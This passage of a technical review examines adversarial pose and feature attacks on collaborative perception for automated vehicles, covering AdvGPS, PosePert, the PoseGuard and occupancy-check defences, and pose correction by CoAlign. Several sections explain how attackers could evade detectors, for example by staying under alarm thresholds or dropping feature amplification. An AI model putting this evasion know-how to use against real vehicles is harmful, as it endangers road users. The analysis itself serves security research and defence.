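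The three standard attacks did less harm than random errors on every model except AttFuse. The multi-step I-FGSM did less harm than single-step FGSM on all five models. A likely reason is that repeated steps fit the error to quirks of the substitute model that the targets don't share. The position-altering score for V2X-ViT may be a copying error, because the paper gives the same score for the white-box version, both with and without changes to the angles.

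The paper's tests of the three parts of the objective show a similar pattern. In these tests, the attack targeted CoBEVT and changed all six pose numbers.

| Attack on CoBEVT | AP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.904 |
| Detection loss only (D_task) | 0.634 |
| Random errors | 0.577 |
| Feature distribution only (D_dist) | 0.532 |
| Point movement only (D_app) | 0.423 |
| All three | 0.403 |

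Point movement alone accounts for 0.481 of the 0.501 loss, although its score for a pure shift is the same in every direction, and the permitted angles change that only slightly. Detection loss, the only part that measures whether objects go undetected, did less harm than random errors. Its AP of 0.634 matches that of I-FGSM with all six pose numbers, which suggests that the two attacks were effectively the same.

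The way detectors sort points into cells may explain why detection loss was a poor guide. In the FLAT study, Li, Wen and colleagues avoided calculating gradients through PointPillars because sorting points into columns blocks them. The output of such detectors can still change smoothly as a point moves within its cell, but the gradient misses the sudden change when the point crosses into another cell. A shift of a metre moves most points into different cells, so a gradient calculated from tiny movements may predict its effect badly. AdvGPS does not explain how its method handles this problem with either encoder.

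These results suggest that AdvGPS may work well mainly because it produces large errors that differ between vehicles, with some help from the feature score. This is an inference, since the paper does not report the chosen offsets or test large random ones. If it is correct, an attacker could do nearly as much harm without a substitute model or gradients, which would make the attack easier than the paper implies.

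### White-box results

The white-box results are weaker evidence than their label implies, because only the AttFuse test gave the attacker access to the target model. Li and colleagues calculated these poses on AttFuse with its PointPillars encoder, then reused them on the other four models. For those four, the attacker knew the encoder but not the fusion method.

Knowing the encoder helped attacks based on detection loss. Under I-FGSM, F-Cooper's AP was 0.443 with poses calculated on AttFuse and 0.601 with poses calculated on the VoxelNet substitute. The first score is well below the 0.526 for random errors, so an attacker can use gradients to find harmful pose errors when the substitute resembles the target.

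On AttFuse, the most harmful white-box attack on x, y and z lowered the score to 0.550. AdvGPS lowered it to 0.502 without access to the target. An attacker with full access could have chosen the AdvGPS poses, so the white-box search had not found the worst permitted error. A defence that withstands these attacks might still fail against a better search. Because an attacker chooses only a few numbers per vehicle, trying many combinations is a realistic alternative to using gradients.

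### Changing one pose number at a time

Li and colleagues also ran black-box tests in which each attack could change only one number in the pose. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The angles θx, θy and θz are rotations about the three axes, and θz is the heading.

| Number changed | V2X-ViT, position-altering | V2X-ViT, AdvGPS | CoBEVT, position-altering | CoBEVT, AdvGPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
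| x | 0.676 | 0.453 | 0.664 | 0.450 |
| y | 0.615 | 0.396 | 0.609 | 0.377 |
| z | 0.783 | 0.737 | 0.759 | 0.732 |
| θx | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| θy | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.781 | 0.780 |
| θz | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.783 | 0.783 |

Horizontal position matters most. AdvGPS pushed both models below the single-vehicle score by changing either x or y alone. The y error was more harmful, perhaps because most roads in the test scenes follow the map's x axis. A y error would then move cars sideways, which lowers IoU more than an equal lengthwise shift.

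Changing y alone also did more harm than changing x, y and z together. V2X-ViT scored 0.396 when only y changed and 0.433 when all three did, and CoBEVT scored 0.377 and 0.397. An attack on all three could have left x and z unchanged, so a perfect search would have done at least as much harm as changing y alone. But moving the points along any axis raises the D_app score, so maximising it does not favour leaving x and z unchanged. This is further evidence that AdvGPS maximises something other than the damage to its targets.

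The angle results are harder to explain. Under both attacks, all three angles gave an AP of about 0.80 on V2X-ViT and 0.78 on CoBEVT, down from 0.928 and 0.904 without an attack. Such small angles should not cause losses of about 0.12. A heading error of 0.141° shifts a car that is 50 m from the collaborator by 12 cm, too little to turn most correct detections into misses. The three angles should also have different effects, since a heading error moves objects horizontally while the other two mainly change their height.

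The scores are nearly identical across different angles and attacks, which suggests that something other than the angle or the attack lowered them. For example, the attack software may process the data differently from the test without an attack, and lose accuracy even when the pose error is negligible. The paper does not discuss the pattern. Running the attack software with zero added error would show whether this happened.

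If the same problem affected the main results, about 0.12 of the reported loss on V2X-ViT and CoBEVT would not come from false poses. The problem would affect comparisons between random errors and AdvGPS less, provided both used the same software. The share of the loss due to random errors would then fall, from 68% to about 58% on V2X-ViT.

The tests also don't show that fusion networks are insensitive to orientation, because the strict limit in AdvGPS may be the main reason its angle attacks had so little effect. FLAT allowed rotation errors of 0.01, or about 0.57° if the value is in radians, and let them vary within a sweep. Its rotation attack lowered AP for the easiest cars to 0.024, compared with 0.117 for the position attack. *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that random heading errors generally did less harm than position errors, but any such comparison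 depends on the ranges chosen.

Adding the angles to an attack on position changed AP by at most 0.011 and made the attack slightly weaker on V2VAM, V2X-ViT and CoBEVT. An attacker limited to these ranges would gain little from also falsifying orientation.

### What the attacker would need

Because AdvGPS edits poses after localisation, its results apply more directly to a dishonest collaborator than to a radio attacker.

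AdvGPS is "black-box" only in the sense that it does not use the target model's internals. It still uses the LiDAR point clouds of the ego vehicle and its collaborators, plus the true position of every labelled object. A roadside radio attacker would have none of this data at the moment of attack. A dishonest collaborator would have its own point cloud and perhaps the shared features, and could replace the true labels with its own, less accurate detections.

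In practice, an attacker without labels may be able to do almost as much harm. Using only the point movement score brought CoBEVT's AP to 0.423, just 0.020 above the result with all three scores. Calculating that score requires no labels or detector, and for a pure shift it doesn't require the point cloud either.

Speed could be another obstacle. Each of the ten steps requires running the substitute and then calculating backwards through it. At ten frames a second, the attacker would have 100 ms for all ten steps and the transmission. Li and colleagues used two high-end graphics cards but did not report the time per frame. They did not need to work in real time because they saved the false poses before testing them on the target models.

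AdvGPS may differ most from a real attack in the number of vehicles it targets. It changes the poses of the nearby vehicles together, so the ego vehicle has no reliable collaborator whose data could compensate. However, a dishonest collaborator controls only its own pose, and a single radio transmitter cannot give each vehicle its own small error. AdvGPS does not show how the loss changes with the number of attacked vehicles, but *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested altered feature maps from one attacker and from several, up to four.

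The evidence also comes from only one simulated town and one IoU threshold, and the AdvGPS tests include no late-fusion method. On a real road, the attack would combine with existing pose errors, which could increase or reduce the total error.

None of the five models had a dedicated step for correcting poses. Ni and colleagues tested CoAlign, which has one, against a much cruder attack that gives all collaborators the same position. CoAlign's AP on OPV2V fell from 0.966 to 0.791, about the same as the single-vehicle score of 0.786, while V2X-ViT's fell to 0.696. The errors in this attack are often far larger than those in AdvGPS, so the result does not show how CoAlign would handle a well-chosen error of one metre.

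### Would the errors look natural?

Li and colleagues call the attack stealthy because its errors stay within the limits they took from real measurements, and because the shifted point clouds look much like those with random errors. They did not test any detector of false poses.

A single AdvGPS error would probably look normal. The largest horizontal error in the attack is 1.58 m. With an average horizontal error of 1.118 m, about 21% of ordinary errors would exceed that, assuming errors in x and y are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Checking one pose at a time therefore could not reject errors of this size without also rejecting many genuine poses.

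AdvGPS chooses the error for each frame separately, and nothing in its objective keeps the error similar from one frame to the next. If the best offset in y changed from +1.118 m to −1.118 m between two frames a tenth of a second apart, the vehicle would appear to jump 2.24 m sideways, adding about 80 km/h to its apparent speed. A simple check against the vehicle's previous pose would reveal the jump. The paper doesn't report how often such jumps occur, and the attack may in practice choose similar offsets for many frames.

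Ordinary localisation errors usually persist, because a building that reflects a satellite signal still does so a moment later. An attacker who wanted natural-looking errors would have to choose one offset and change it slowly. The paper's closest test used a fixed maximum offset, which left AttFuse at 0.651. This suggests that a slowly changing attack might do less damage than the attacks in the main results, although a constant offset chosen by optimisation could do more damage than the one tested.

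FLAT offers some evidence that requiring a smooth position error need not weaken an attack much. When Li, Wen and colleagues made the error follow a smooth curve during each sweep, AP for the easiest cars fell to 0.125, compared with 0.117 without this requirement. The smooth and unrestricted errors also did almost equal harm to a second detector that the attack had not used in its search. But each curve covered only one sweep, which they treated as lasting half a second because labels were available only at that interval. The real LiDAR completed a sweep in 0.05 seconds. The test therefore doesn't show whether an attacker could keep an error both smooth and harmful over many frames.

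*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) treats detectability more directly. It studies robots that falsify their positions to attract pickup requests they never serve. These robots are designed to account for a monitor that checks them, and they give up some influence by using smaller position errors that are harder to detect. A comparable study of collaborative perception would measure how much an attacker can reduce AP at a given probability of detection, instead of assuming that every error below a fixed limit goes undetected.

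### Replications and later research

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the AdvGPS experiment or tested its poses on real recordings. The paper appeared in 2024 at ICRA, a major robotics conference. Its university record lists six Scopus citations, with no date for the count.

The closest work to a reimplementation of AdvGPS is the simulator in *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites AdvGPS and includes both a random-bias attack and a position-altering attack on GPS data. However, its evaluation covers only changes to LiDAR points, so it provides no second measurement of the harm from false poses. It also defines the position-altering attack as a displacement far beyond normal errors, while the AdvGPS attack of the same name is gradient-based and stays within normal limits,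 so results from the two versions would not be comparable.

Most later security research concerns falsified features. He et al. mention AdvGPS as an attack on pose information, but test their defence only against altered feature maps. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) also assumes that any vehicle's features may be false, including the ego vehicle's. Research on pose errors still mainly uses random noise, as in the October 2026 tests by Yazgan et al.

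PosePert, an attack in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), has an aim closer to that of AdvGPS. It makes the ego vehicle perceive another car in a slightly wrong position or orientation, and updates the error over consecutive frames. But it alters the shared feature map, which requires a dishonest collaborator, and it shifts one chosen car instead of everything the collaborator sees.

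## Can small misplacements cause unsafe driving?

Small misplacements can cause unsafe driving, at least in simulation. In the PosePert attack, a dishonest collaborator alters shared features rather than spoofing GPS. When the attack shifted one car's perceived position by up to half a metre, the ego vehicle braked needlessly in 9 of 12 runs, and its collision risk rose in 4 of 10 other runs. Tests with random pose errors are more reassuring, because some planners barely react to errors below a metre. But at least one of those planners depends little on shared data, and random errors behave differently from persistent ones.

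### From a detection to a driving decision

In most automated vehicles, detections pass through several more stages before they affect driving. A tracker links detections of the same object in successive frames and estimates the object's velocity. A predictor extends each track a few seconds into the future. The planner then chooses a path and speed that keep clear of the predicted positions, and a controller steers and brakes.

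A position error can shrink or grow before it reaches the planner. The tracker smooths out a single bad frame, but a consistent error over several frames changes the estimated velocity. The resulting position error then grows with every second of prediction. The planner may leave enough room that the error doesn't matter, or it may brake because the error places another car just inside the ego vehicle's lane.

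AP measures only the first stage, and it gives parked cars the same weight as cars in the ego vehicle's path. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a box shifted sideways by half a metre can still count as correct. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a planning-aware AP that counts only unobstructed objects relevant to the vehicle's motion. This metric measures how far the corners of each box have moved, because planning depends on how much clearance the vehicle has.

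*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that ordinary detection scores correlated strongly with driving performance in simulation, although all its experiments used the same planner design. That supports using one such score, average precision (AP), to compare detectors that are not under attack. An attacker who chooses errors for their effect on driving could break the correlation.

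### How half a metre can look like a lane change

Suppose a car drives beside the ego vehicle in the next lane. The lanes are 3.7 m wide, and each car is 2 m wide and centred in its lane. The other car's near side is then 0.85 m from the lane line, so a false shift of 0.5 m towards the ego vehicle does not put the car over the line.

If the shift builds up over three frames, however, at 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50 m, the car seems to move sideways at 1.7 m/s (0.17 m every tenth of a second). A predictor that assumes constant velocity would place the car in the middle of the ego vehicle's lane two seconds later. The table shows the results for shifts that grow at different rates.

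| Time for the shift to reach 0.5 m | Apparent sideways speed | Predicted sideways error after 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s (3 frames) | 1.7 m/s | 3.8 m |
| 1 s (10 frames) | 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m |
| 5 s (50 frames) | 0.1 m/s | 0.7 m |
| Already constant | 0 | 0.5 m |

A real tracker would smooth the apparent speed, which would usually reduce the error for the fastest shift. A learned predictor could react more or less strongly than this simple one.

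*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows that small changes in a car's position can cause unsafe driving even when no data is falsified. The attacker drives a car along a slightly altered path near an automated vehicle. In one case, deviations of at most 0.5 m over three seconds raised the average sideways error in the car's predicted path from 0.18 to 1.27 m. The predicted path crossed the automated vehicle's path, and the vehicle's planner commanded braking at 12 m/s², above the software's limit for normal driving.

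### What PosePert did

In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao apply the same idea to shared features. The attacker selects a car near the ego vehicle, predicts how the traffic will move and chooses a false path for that car. It then alters the corresponding part of its own feature map, updating its plan every frame. A "move-in" attack makes a car in another lane appear to enter the ego vehicle's path, while a "move-out" attack makes a real obstacle appear to be out of the way.

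The researchers first tested single frames with shifts of 0.5–2 m. They used AttFuse, V2VNet and CoBEVT on OPV2V, AttFuse on the real recordings in V2X-Real, and HEAL on a version of OPV2V with mixed detector architectures. The altered box overlapped the intended false box with an IoU above 0.5 in 75–94% of cases for the three OPV2V models and in 76% of cases on V2X-Real.

For attacks over several frames, the paper limited the intended false position to within 0.5 m of the true one, and this limit stayed the same in every frame. The attack lasted three frames and produced about 1.4 m of "cumulative" tracking error, which led to an average error of roughly 3–5 m in the predicted path. The paper doesn't define "cumulative", but three errors of just under half a metre would add up to about 1.4 m.

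A large prediction error was not always dangerous. Zhang, Zhang and Mao selected scenarios in which the two vehicles were already close, and counted a scenario as dangerous if the other car's predicted path came within 3 m of the ego vehicle. This happened in 19–50% of the 102 OPV2V scenarios, depending on the model and the attacker's knowledge, but in only 7–11% of the 45 V2X-Real scenarios. The attack brought the predicted paths closer together in 45–72% of OPV2V scenarios, so the error was often in a harmless direction.

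Those tests replayed recorded traffic, so the ego vehicle could not react. The closed-loop tests ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the ego vehicle's braking changed what happened next.

| | Move-in | Move-out |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Clear lane, with a car in the next lane | Stopped car partly blocking the lane |
| Attack succeeded | 9 of 12 runs (75%) | 4 of 10 runs (40%) |
| Typical effect | Speed fell by 11.7 km/h in a second | Time to collision fell from 2.6 s to below 1.5 s |
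| Worst effect | Slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h | Still driving at 22 km/h, 0.1 s before impact |

The average deceleration was about 3.3 m/s², which is firm braking but far gentler than the 12 m/s² in the study by Zhang, Hu and colleagues. Some move-out runs ended in collisions, including ones at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h. The obstacle only just blocked the lane, so a small shift was enough to make the lane appear clear.

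With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 43–95% for move-in attacks and 12–74% for move-out attacks. The attacker also searched for roads where the attack was likely to work, and on some of these the car did not brake when the researchers repeated the run. Other attacks failed because the tracker smoothed away the shift, the planner left enough room, or the car returned to its true position in a frame that the attacker had not altered. All the runs used the same driving software at low speed.

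### Why an occupancy check misses small shifts

One existing defence flags a detection that overlaps space another agent has observed to be empty. Whether it raises an alarm depends on the size of the overlap, which is small when a box moves only slightly. If the box around a car 4.5 m long and 2 m wide shifts by 0.5 m, it covers at most 2.25 m² of new ground when the shift is sideways and 1 m² when it is lengthwise. Zhang, Zhang and Mao give an alarm threshold of about 2.7 m², so neither shift would trigger an alarm. Their appendix instead gives 1.7 m², at which the sideways shift could trigger an alarm but the lengthwise one would not.

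On OPV2V, the check detected 47–73% of attacks with shifts of 0.5–2 m, but only 4.6% of those with shifts below 0.5 m. The lower rate is no better than chance, because the researchers had set the check to raise a false alarm in 5% of cases without an attack. On V2X-Real, it detected only 21.5% of attacks with the larger shifts, because the agents' maps of empty space often disagreed even without an attack.

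### How well does PoseGuard work?

Defences that compare whole feature maps also miss PosePert, because it changes well under 1% of the map. Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose a defence called PoseGuard that checks individual objects instead. It first selects objects that could affect the ego vehicle's driving. If the fused box for one of these objects differs from the box based on the ego vehicle's own sensors, PoseGuard compares the agents' features in that small area.

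The paper gives several detection rates for PoseGuard from different tests. The rates from recorded data use thresholds with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Test | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Single frames, shifts of 0.5–2 m, OPV2V | 96–99% |
| Single frames, shifts of 0.5–2 m, V2X-Real | 80.5% |
| Several frames, shifts up to 0.5 m, OPV2V | 58–84% |
| Several frames, shifts up to 0.5 m, V2X-Real | 49–53% |
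| Closed-loop simulation | 22 of 22 runs |
| Single frames, simpler attack without amplified features, OPV2V | 9–15% |

The text also gives a range of 82–99% for single frames on OPV2V, but the lower figure is for a less refined version of the attack. The abstract compares 80% with 11% for the best existing method, and these figures match one row of the several-frame results, for AttFuse on OPV2V.

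The perfect closed-loop result is hard to compare with the others because a run contains many frames, and the paper does not specify how many alarms counted as a detection or how often PoseGuard raised false alarms in runs without an attack. A detector with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check has a 64% chance of raising at least one in 20 independent checks.

The last row shows PoseGuard's main weakness. The full attack amplifies the altered features so that they outweigh those from honest agents, and PoseGuard mostly detects this amplification. Without it, the attack still succeeded in 42–68% of cases on OPV2V. An attacker could therefore skip the amplification and succeed less often, but with a much better chance of going unnoticed.

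### What carries over to a false pose?

If a collaborator's pose shifts by half a metre over three frames, everything it reports, including parked cars and walls, seems to slide sideways. The ego vehicle can see some of these objects itself, so a false pose may be easier to notice than PosePert.

A false pose also gives the attacker less control. A shift to the left could make a car in the right-hand lane appear closer to the ego vehicle, and make an obstacle on the left appear out of its way. Depending on the traffic, the same error could cause needless braking or hide a hazard.

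However, a false pose does not change the strength of the features, so it resembles PosePert's simpler version more than the full attack. PoseGuard's feature comparison might therefore miss many false poses, although the researchers did not test this.

The slow drift from GPS spoofing is also much less likely to resemble a lane change. At FusionRipper's average rate of 3–5 cm a second, the drift would add no more than 10 cm to a two-second prediction. An accumulated error of 0.9 m could still matter, because it would just put the neighbouring car in the earlier example over the lane line.

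A drifting pose could cause faster apparent movement when an object comes into the ego vehicle's view. If the collaborator's data place a hidden car 0.9 m too far left, the car's fused position may shift right within a few frames once the ego vehicle's own sensors detect it. If this shift took half a second, the car would seem to move sideways at 1.8 m/s. No driving test appears to have measured this effect.

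### Planners that tolerate pose errors

Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) report much better tolerance of pose errors in *OmniV2X*. Their planner uses a front camera and a list of objects from a roadside unit, and produces a path without separate tracking and prediction stages. On DAIR-V2X-Seq, a version of DAIR-V2X with continuous sequences, they added relative pose errors ranging from 0.1 m and 0.01 radians to 5 m and 0.5 radians. The planned path stayed close to the human driver's path when the errors were below 1 m and 0.1 radians.

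An orientation error of 0.1 radians (5.7°) displaces an object 50 m from the roadside unit by 5 m. This should strongly affect a planner that relies on the object's exact position. OmniV2X probably did not react strongly because it relies little on shared data. Roadside data reduced its path error by only 5.6% on average, or about 5 cm, and by 11.9% on a harder subset of scenes. Removing 30% of the shared objects and adding a detection error of 0.5 m raised the average path error only from 0.853 to 0.869 m.

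Training data may be one reason planners make so little use of shared information. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,158 causes of braking in data from V2Xverse, a simulator for collaborative driving. The ego vehicle could see 97.7% of these causes itself, so a planner can learn from these examples with little use of data from other agents. A planner that used shared data more effectively could avoid more hidden hazards, but misplaced data would probably affect it more.

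The noise test by Peng and colleagues was also open-loop, meaning it compared the planned path with the human driver's path but did not let the vehicle follow the plan. In *Defer to Plan* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), pose noise at a level of 0.6 raised the average path error of two planners by 4.0% and 5.5%. But two systems in the same study had nearly equal path errors without added noise, 0.619 and 0.629 m, and their closed-loop driving scores were 77 and 39. An increase of about 5% in path error is therefore weak evidence that a pose error is harmless.

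Collaboration can also matter much more in closed-loop tests. In *Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* (2024), which introduced V2Xverse, shared data raised a LiDAR-based system's driving score by 98%. The study tested the system's tolerance of pose errors on perception datasets, so those results do not show how the errors would affect its driving.

### Random noise and persistent bias

If a reported position has an independent random error in every frame, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, then at ten frames a second the change in error between consecutive frames gives a false speed with a standard deviation of about 7 m/s. Averaging 20 frames reduces the position error to about 0.11 m. A constant bias of 0.5 m adds no false speed, but averaging does not reduce it. Random noise can therefore disturb a predictor more than a constant bias of the same size, but is much easier to filter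 out.

In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) measured how random errors in a sender's position affected five predictors trained on clean data. When the position errors had a standard deviation of 2 m, prediction errors rose by as much as six times. Even for objects that the ego vehicle's own sensors had seen during more than 90% of the input period, the average error of DeMo++, one of the most accurate predictors, rose by about 52%.

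Training two predictors on noisy positions kept their errors within about 1.2 times the original level for noise up to 2 m, and about 1.5 times for noise up to 5 m. A Kalman filter helped much less. But the added noise was centred on zero, so these results do not apply to a persistent bias.

*Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026), a study of road mapping, models localisation error as a ramp, as Gaussian noise and as a smooth wave. Tests could apply the same patterns to a collaborator's pose in a closed-loop simulator to find out whether slow drift affects driving differently from random noise.

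## Can the fusion system correct a wrong pose?

A fusion system can often correct a wrong pose if the agents detect several of the same objects and the error is small enough for the system to match those objects correctly. In simulation, the CoAlign method cut the median relative pose error by three quarters. But correction can make a large error worse, and a collaborator can defeat it by falsifying its detections as well as its pose. No published study appears to have tested a pose-correcting method on optimised errors like those in AdvGPS.

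### Tolerating an error and correcting it

A correcting system estimates the pose error and realigns the collaborator's data, while a tolerant fusion network leaves the wrong pose in place and limits the damage. *A Survey on Intermediate Fusion Methods for Collaborative Perception* (Yazgan, Graf and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes methods that fix errors before fusion from methods that handle misalignment during it.

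The difference between tolerating a false pose and correcting it matters most for objects that the ego vehicle cannot see. A tolerant network can rely on the ego vehicle's own data for a car that both agents detect, but it has only the misplaced data for a hidden car. It can lower its confidence in the hidden car but has little basis for moving it. Correction can restore the hidden car's position because a false pose shifts and rotates all of a collaborator's data as a rigid block. The system can estimate the error from objects that both agents see, then apply the same correction to the rest of the collaborator's data.

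### Training with noisy poses

The simplest way to make a network tolerate pose errors is to add random errors to the poses during training while keeping the true boxes as the targets. The network then learns to detect cars whose features are slightly out of place. As the *RSSA* results showed, this usually lowers accuracy somewhat when the poses are exact.

Vadivelu, Ren and colleagues (2020) found the same trade-off in *Learning to Communicate and Correct Pose Errors* when they trained V2VNet on noisy poses. They argue that a network trained on exact poses relies too heavily on incoming data, while one trained on noisy poses discards too much useful information. With pose noise of 0.2 m and 2°, adding a second vehicle reduced V2VNet's performance even after training on noisy poses.

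A network that processes one frame at a time cannot distinguish a persistent error from a random one of the same size, so training on noisy poses should help against both. Past frames can help with random errors, but not with a slow drift. The network that Yazgan and colleagues tested on DAIR-V2X uses past frames to adjust the current features cautiously instead of overwriting them.

### How V2X-ViT tolerates misalignment

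*V2X-ViT* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) builds tolerance to pose errors into the network's structure by alternating two forms of attention. Attention replaces each cell's features with a weighted average of features from several cells, using weights that the network calculates from the features themselves.

The first form of attention compares the same cell across different agents, with separate learned parameters for vehicles and roadside units. If a pose error moved a car's features into a neighbouring cell, this comparison alone would miss the car. The second form, multi-scale window attention, divides a single agent's feature map into square windows and mixes features between cells in the same window.

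The windows are 4, 8 and 16 cells wide, or at least 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 m, since the input grid has 0.4 m cells. Large windows spread a displaced car's features over several metres, so the next comparison across agents may combine them with the correct features. Small windows preserve detail, and a further learned step weights the results from the three sizes.

Xu and colleagues first trained the network on exact poses, then continued with noise of 0.2 m and 0.2° and a delay of 100 ms. On the simulated V2XSet data, the network's AP at IoU 0.7 was 0.712 under ideal conditions and 0.614 with the noise and delay. A version with plain attention scored 0.478 with the same noise and delay. Adding the windows raised this to 0.519, and weighting the window sizes raised it to 0.548. The remaining gain came from the separate parameters for each agent type and a module that accounts for delay.

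### Learning to correct the pose

Vadivelu and colleagues added three modules to V2VNet. The first, pose regression, uses the reported poses to convert a collaborator's feature map into the ego vehicle's coordinate frame. A neural network then compares the two vehicles' maps and estimates the remaining shift in x, y and heading, which the system uses to adjust the relative pose.

The second module makes the estimates consistent. With three vehicles, for example, the estimated poses from A to B and from B to C may conflict with the one from A to C. The module searches for a single set of vehicle poses that fits all the pairs as well as possible. It models errors with a Student's t-distribution, which allows for occasional large mistakes, and weights each estimate by

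w = o × k / (k − ℓ)

Here o is the fraction of the two feature maps that overlaps, and k is a constant set to 120. The term ℓ is the sum of two log-probabilities that measure how well the estimate fits the current set of poses. An estimate with ℓ = −120 would get half the weight of one with ℓ = 0 and the same overlap. The module alternates between updating the poses and updating the weights.

The third module reduces the influence of data that remain badly aligned. A network gives each collaborator j a score s_j between 0 and 1, and the system converts the scores into weights:

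a_j = s_j / (α + sum of all scores)

Without the learned constant α, two badly aligned collaborators with scores of 0.05 would each get a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.1, each would get 0.25. If α is much larger than the scores, the system can ignore almost all incoming data.

The next table gives AP at IoU 0.7 on V2V-Sim, a simulated dataset with up to seven communicating vehicles per scene. The column headings give the standard deviations of the noise.

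| Modules added to V2VNet | No noise | 0.4 m, 4° | 0.8 m, 8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.901 | 0.350 | 0.371 |
| Regression | 0.878 | 0.772 | 0.603 |
| Down-weighting | 0.904 | 0.677 | 0.676 |
| Regression and consistency | 0.889 | 0.822 | 0.610 |
| Regression and down-weighting | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.760 |
| All three | 0.899 | 0.864 | 0.763 |

The heading noise is severe, since an error of 4° shifts the apparent position of an object 50 m away by 3.5 m. At 4°, correction alone did better than down-weighting alone. At 8°, down-weighting alone did better, probably because a poor correction is worse than ignoring the data. Part of the gain over plain V2VNet may come from training, because the modules were trained on noisy poses, and plain V2VNet apparently was not.

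At the lower noise level, regression reduced the average error in relative position from 1.55 m to 0.25 m. The root-mean-square error, which weights large mistakes more heavily, was still 0.64 m. The consistency module lowered that to 0.20 m and the average to 0.12 m. However, when only two vehicles communicate, this module just averages the estimates from the two directions, so an ego vehicle with a single spoofed collaborator would have no third vehicle to help expose a mistake.

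Vadivelu and colleagues also tested noise with a constant bias, and performance stayed well above that of a single vehicle working alone. They do not specify whether each vehicle received a different bias, so the result, like that of the bias test in *RSSA*, is weak evidence about what happens when only one vehicle is spoofed.

### How CoAlign corrects a pose

The regression module needs accurate poses as training targets. CoAlign, by Lu and colleagues, does not need them because its correction step has no trained parameters. That step uses detected objects as landmarks.

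First, each agent detects objects with its own sensors and estimates how uncertain each box is. For the x coordinate, training minimises

L_x = (x̂ − x_0)² / (2σ_x²) + log(σ_x²) / 2

where x̂ is the estimated centre, x_0 the true centre and σ_x² the variance that the network predicts. A large variance reduces the penalty for a misplaced box but increases the second term. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so the network learns to predict larger variances for boxes that it tends to misplace. CoAlign treats y in the same way and uses a similar loss for the heading, adapted to angles.

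Each agent then sends its reported pose, its boxes with their variances, and its feature map. The receiver uses the reported poses to convert all the boxes to common coordinates and clusters those that lie close together. Each cluster should represent one object, and a cluster with boxes from two or more agents represents a co-visible object.

Next, the receiver builds a graph with one node for each agent and one for each object. An edge joins an agent to every object that it detected. CoAlign adjusts the poses at the nodes to minimise

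E = Σ e_jk^T Ω_jk e_jk, with e_jk = z_jk⁻¹ ∘ (ξ_j⁻¹ ∘ χ_k)

The sum covers all the edges. The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| j, k | An agent and an object |
| ξ_j | The pose of agent j: x, y and heading |
| χ_k | The pose of object k, in the same common coordinates |
| z_jk | The pose of object k relative to agent j, as agent j detected it |
| ∘ and ⁻¹ | Combining two poses, and inverting a pose |
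| e_jk | The disagreement between the graph and the detection, in x, y and heading |
| ^T | The transpose, which turns the column of three numbers into a row |
| Ω_jk | A diagonal matrix containing 1/σ_x², 1/σ_y² and 1/σ_θ² for that box, where θ is the heading |

ξ_j⁻¹ ∘ χ_k is where agent j should see object k if the current poses are right. If that matches the detection, e_jk is zero. Each edge adds e_x²/σ_x² + e_y²/σ_y² + e_θ²/σ_θ² to the total. A disagreement of 0.3 m adds 9 if the box has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, but only 1 if it is 0.3 m.

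CoAlign keeps the ego vehicle's pose fixed so that the solution is unique. Otherwise, every agent and object could move together without changing any of the disagreements. A standard numerical method then adjusts the other poses in small steps. The ego vehicle uses the corrected relative poses to align the feature maps, then fuses the maps at several resolutions because coarser maps are less sensitive to any remaining error.

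No term in the sum keeps an agent near its reported pose, which affects the result only through the starting point and the clustering. If the clusters are correct, the result can therefore be completely free of the error from a false GNSS position.

### An example with three shared cars

Suppose the collaborator in the street scene reports a position 1.0 m too far north and 0.5 m too far west, with the correct heading. The ego vehicle faces north, so the collaborator's data shift 1.0 m ahead and 0.5 m to the left. The table gives the positions of three cars that both agents detect, in metres ahead of the ego vehicle and to its left.

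| Car | Ego vehicle's detection | Collaborator's detection after conversion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (20.0, 3.5) | (21.1, 3.9) | (1.1, 0.4) |
| B | (32.0, −3.5) | (32.9, −2.9) | (0.9, 0.6) |
| C | (45.0, 3.5) | (46.0, 4.0) | (1.0, 0.5) |

The differences vary because neither agent's boxes are perfect. If all the boxes are equally uncertain and the heading stays fixed, minimising E gives the average difference, (1.0, 0.5). The ego vehicle subtracts this from all the collaborator's data, which corrects the hidden car's position from (36.0, −9.5) to (35.0, −10.0), although the ego vehicle has never detected that car.

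The variances matter when one box is imprecise. Suppose car C's difference were 1.6 m ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, and the other two had standard deviations of 0.1 m. A plain average would give 1.20 m, while the weighted average would give 1.02 m.

In principle, one shared car is enough to correct the pose, because its box has both a position and a heading. But any error in that box's heading would pass directly into the collaborator's pose. Two cars 30 m apart determine the heading much more accurately. If each position difference has a random error of 0.1 m, the line between the cars gives the heading to within about 0.3°.

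### How well CoAlign works

With noise of 0.6 m and 0.6° on OPV2V, CoAlign reduced the median relative pose error to 25% of its original value. The next table shows the effect on AP at IoU 0.7.

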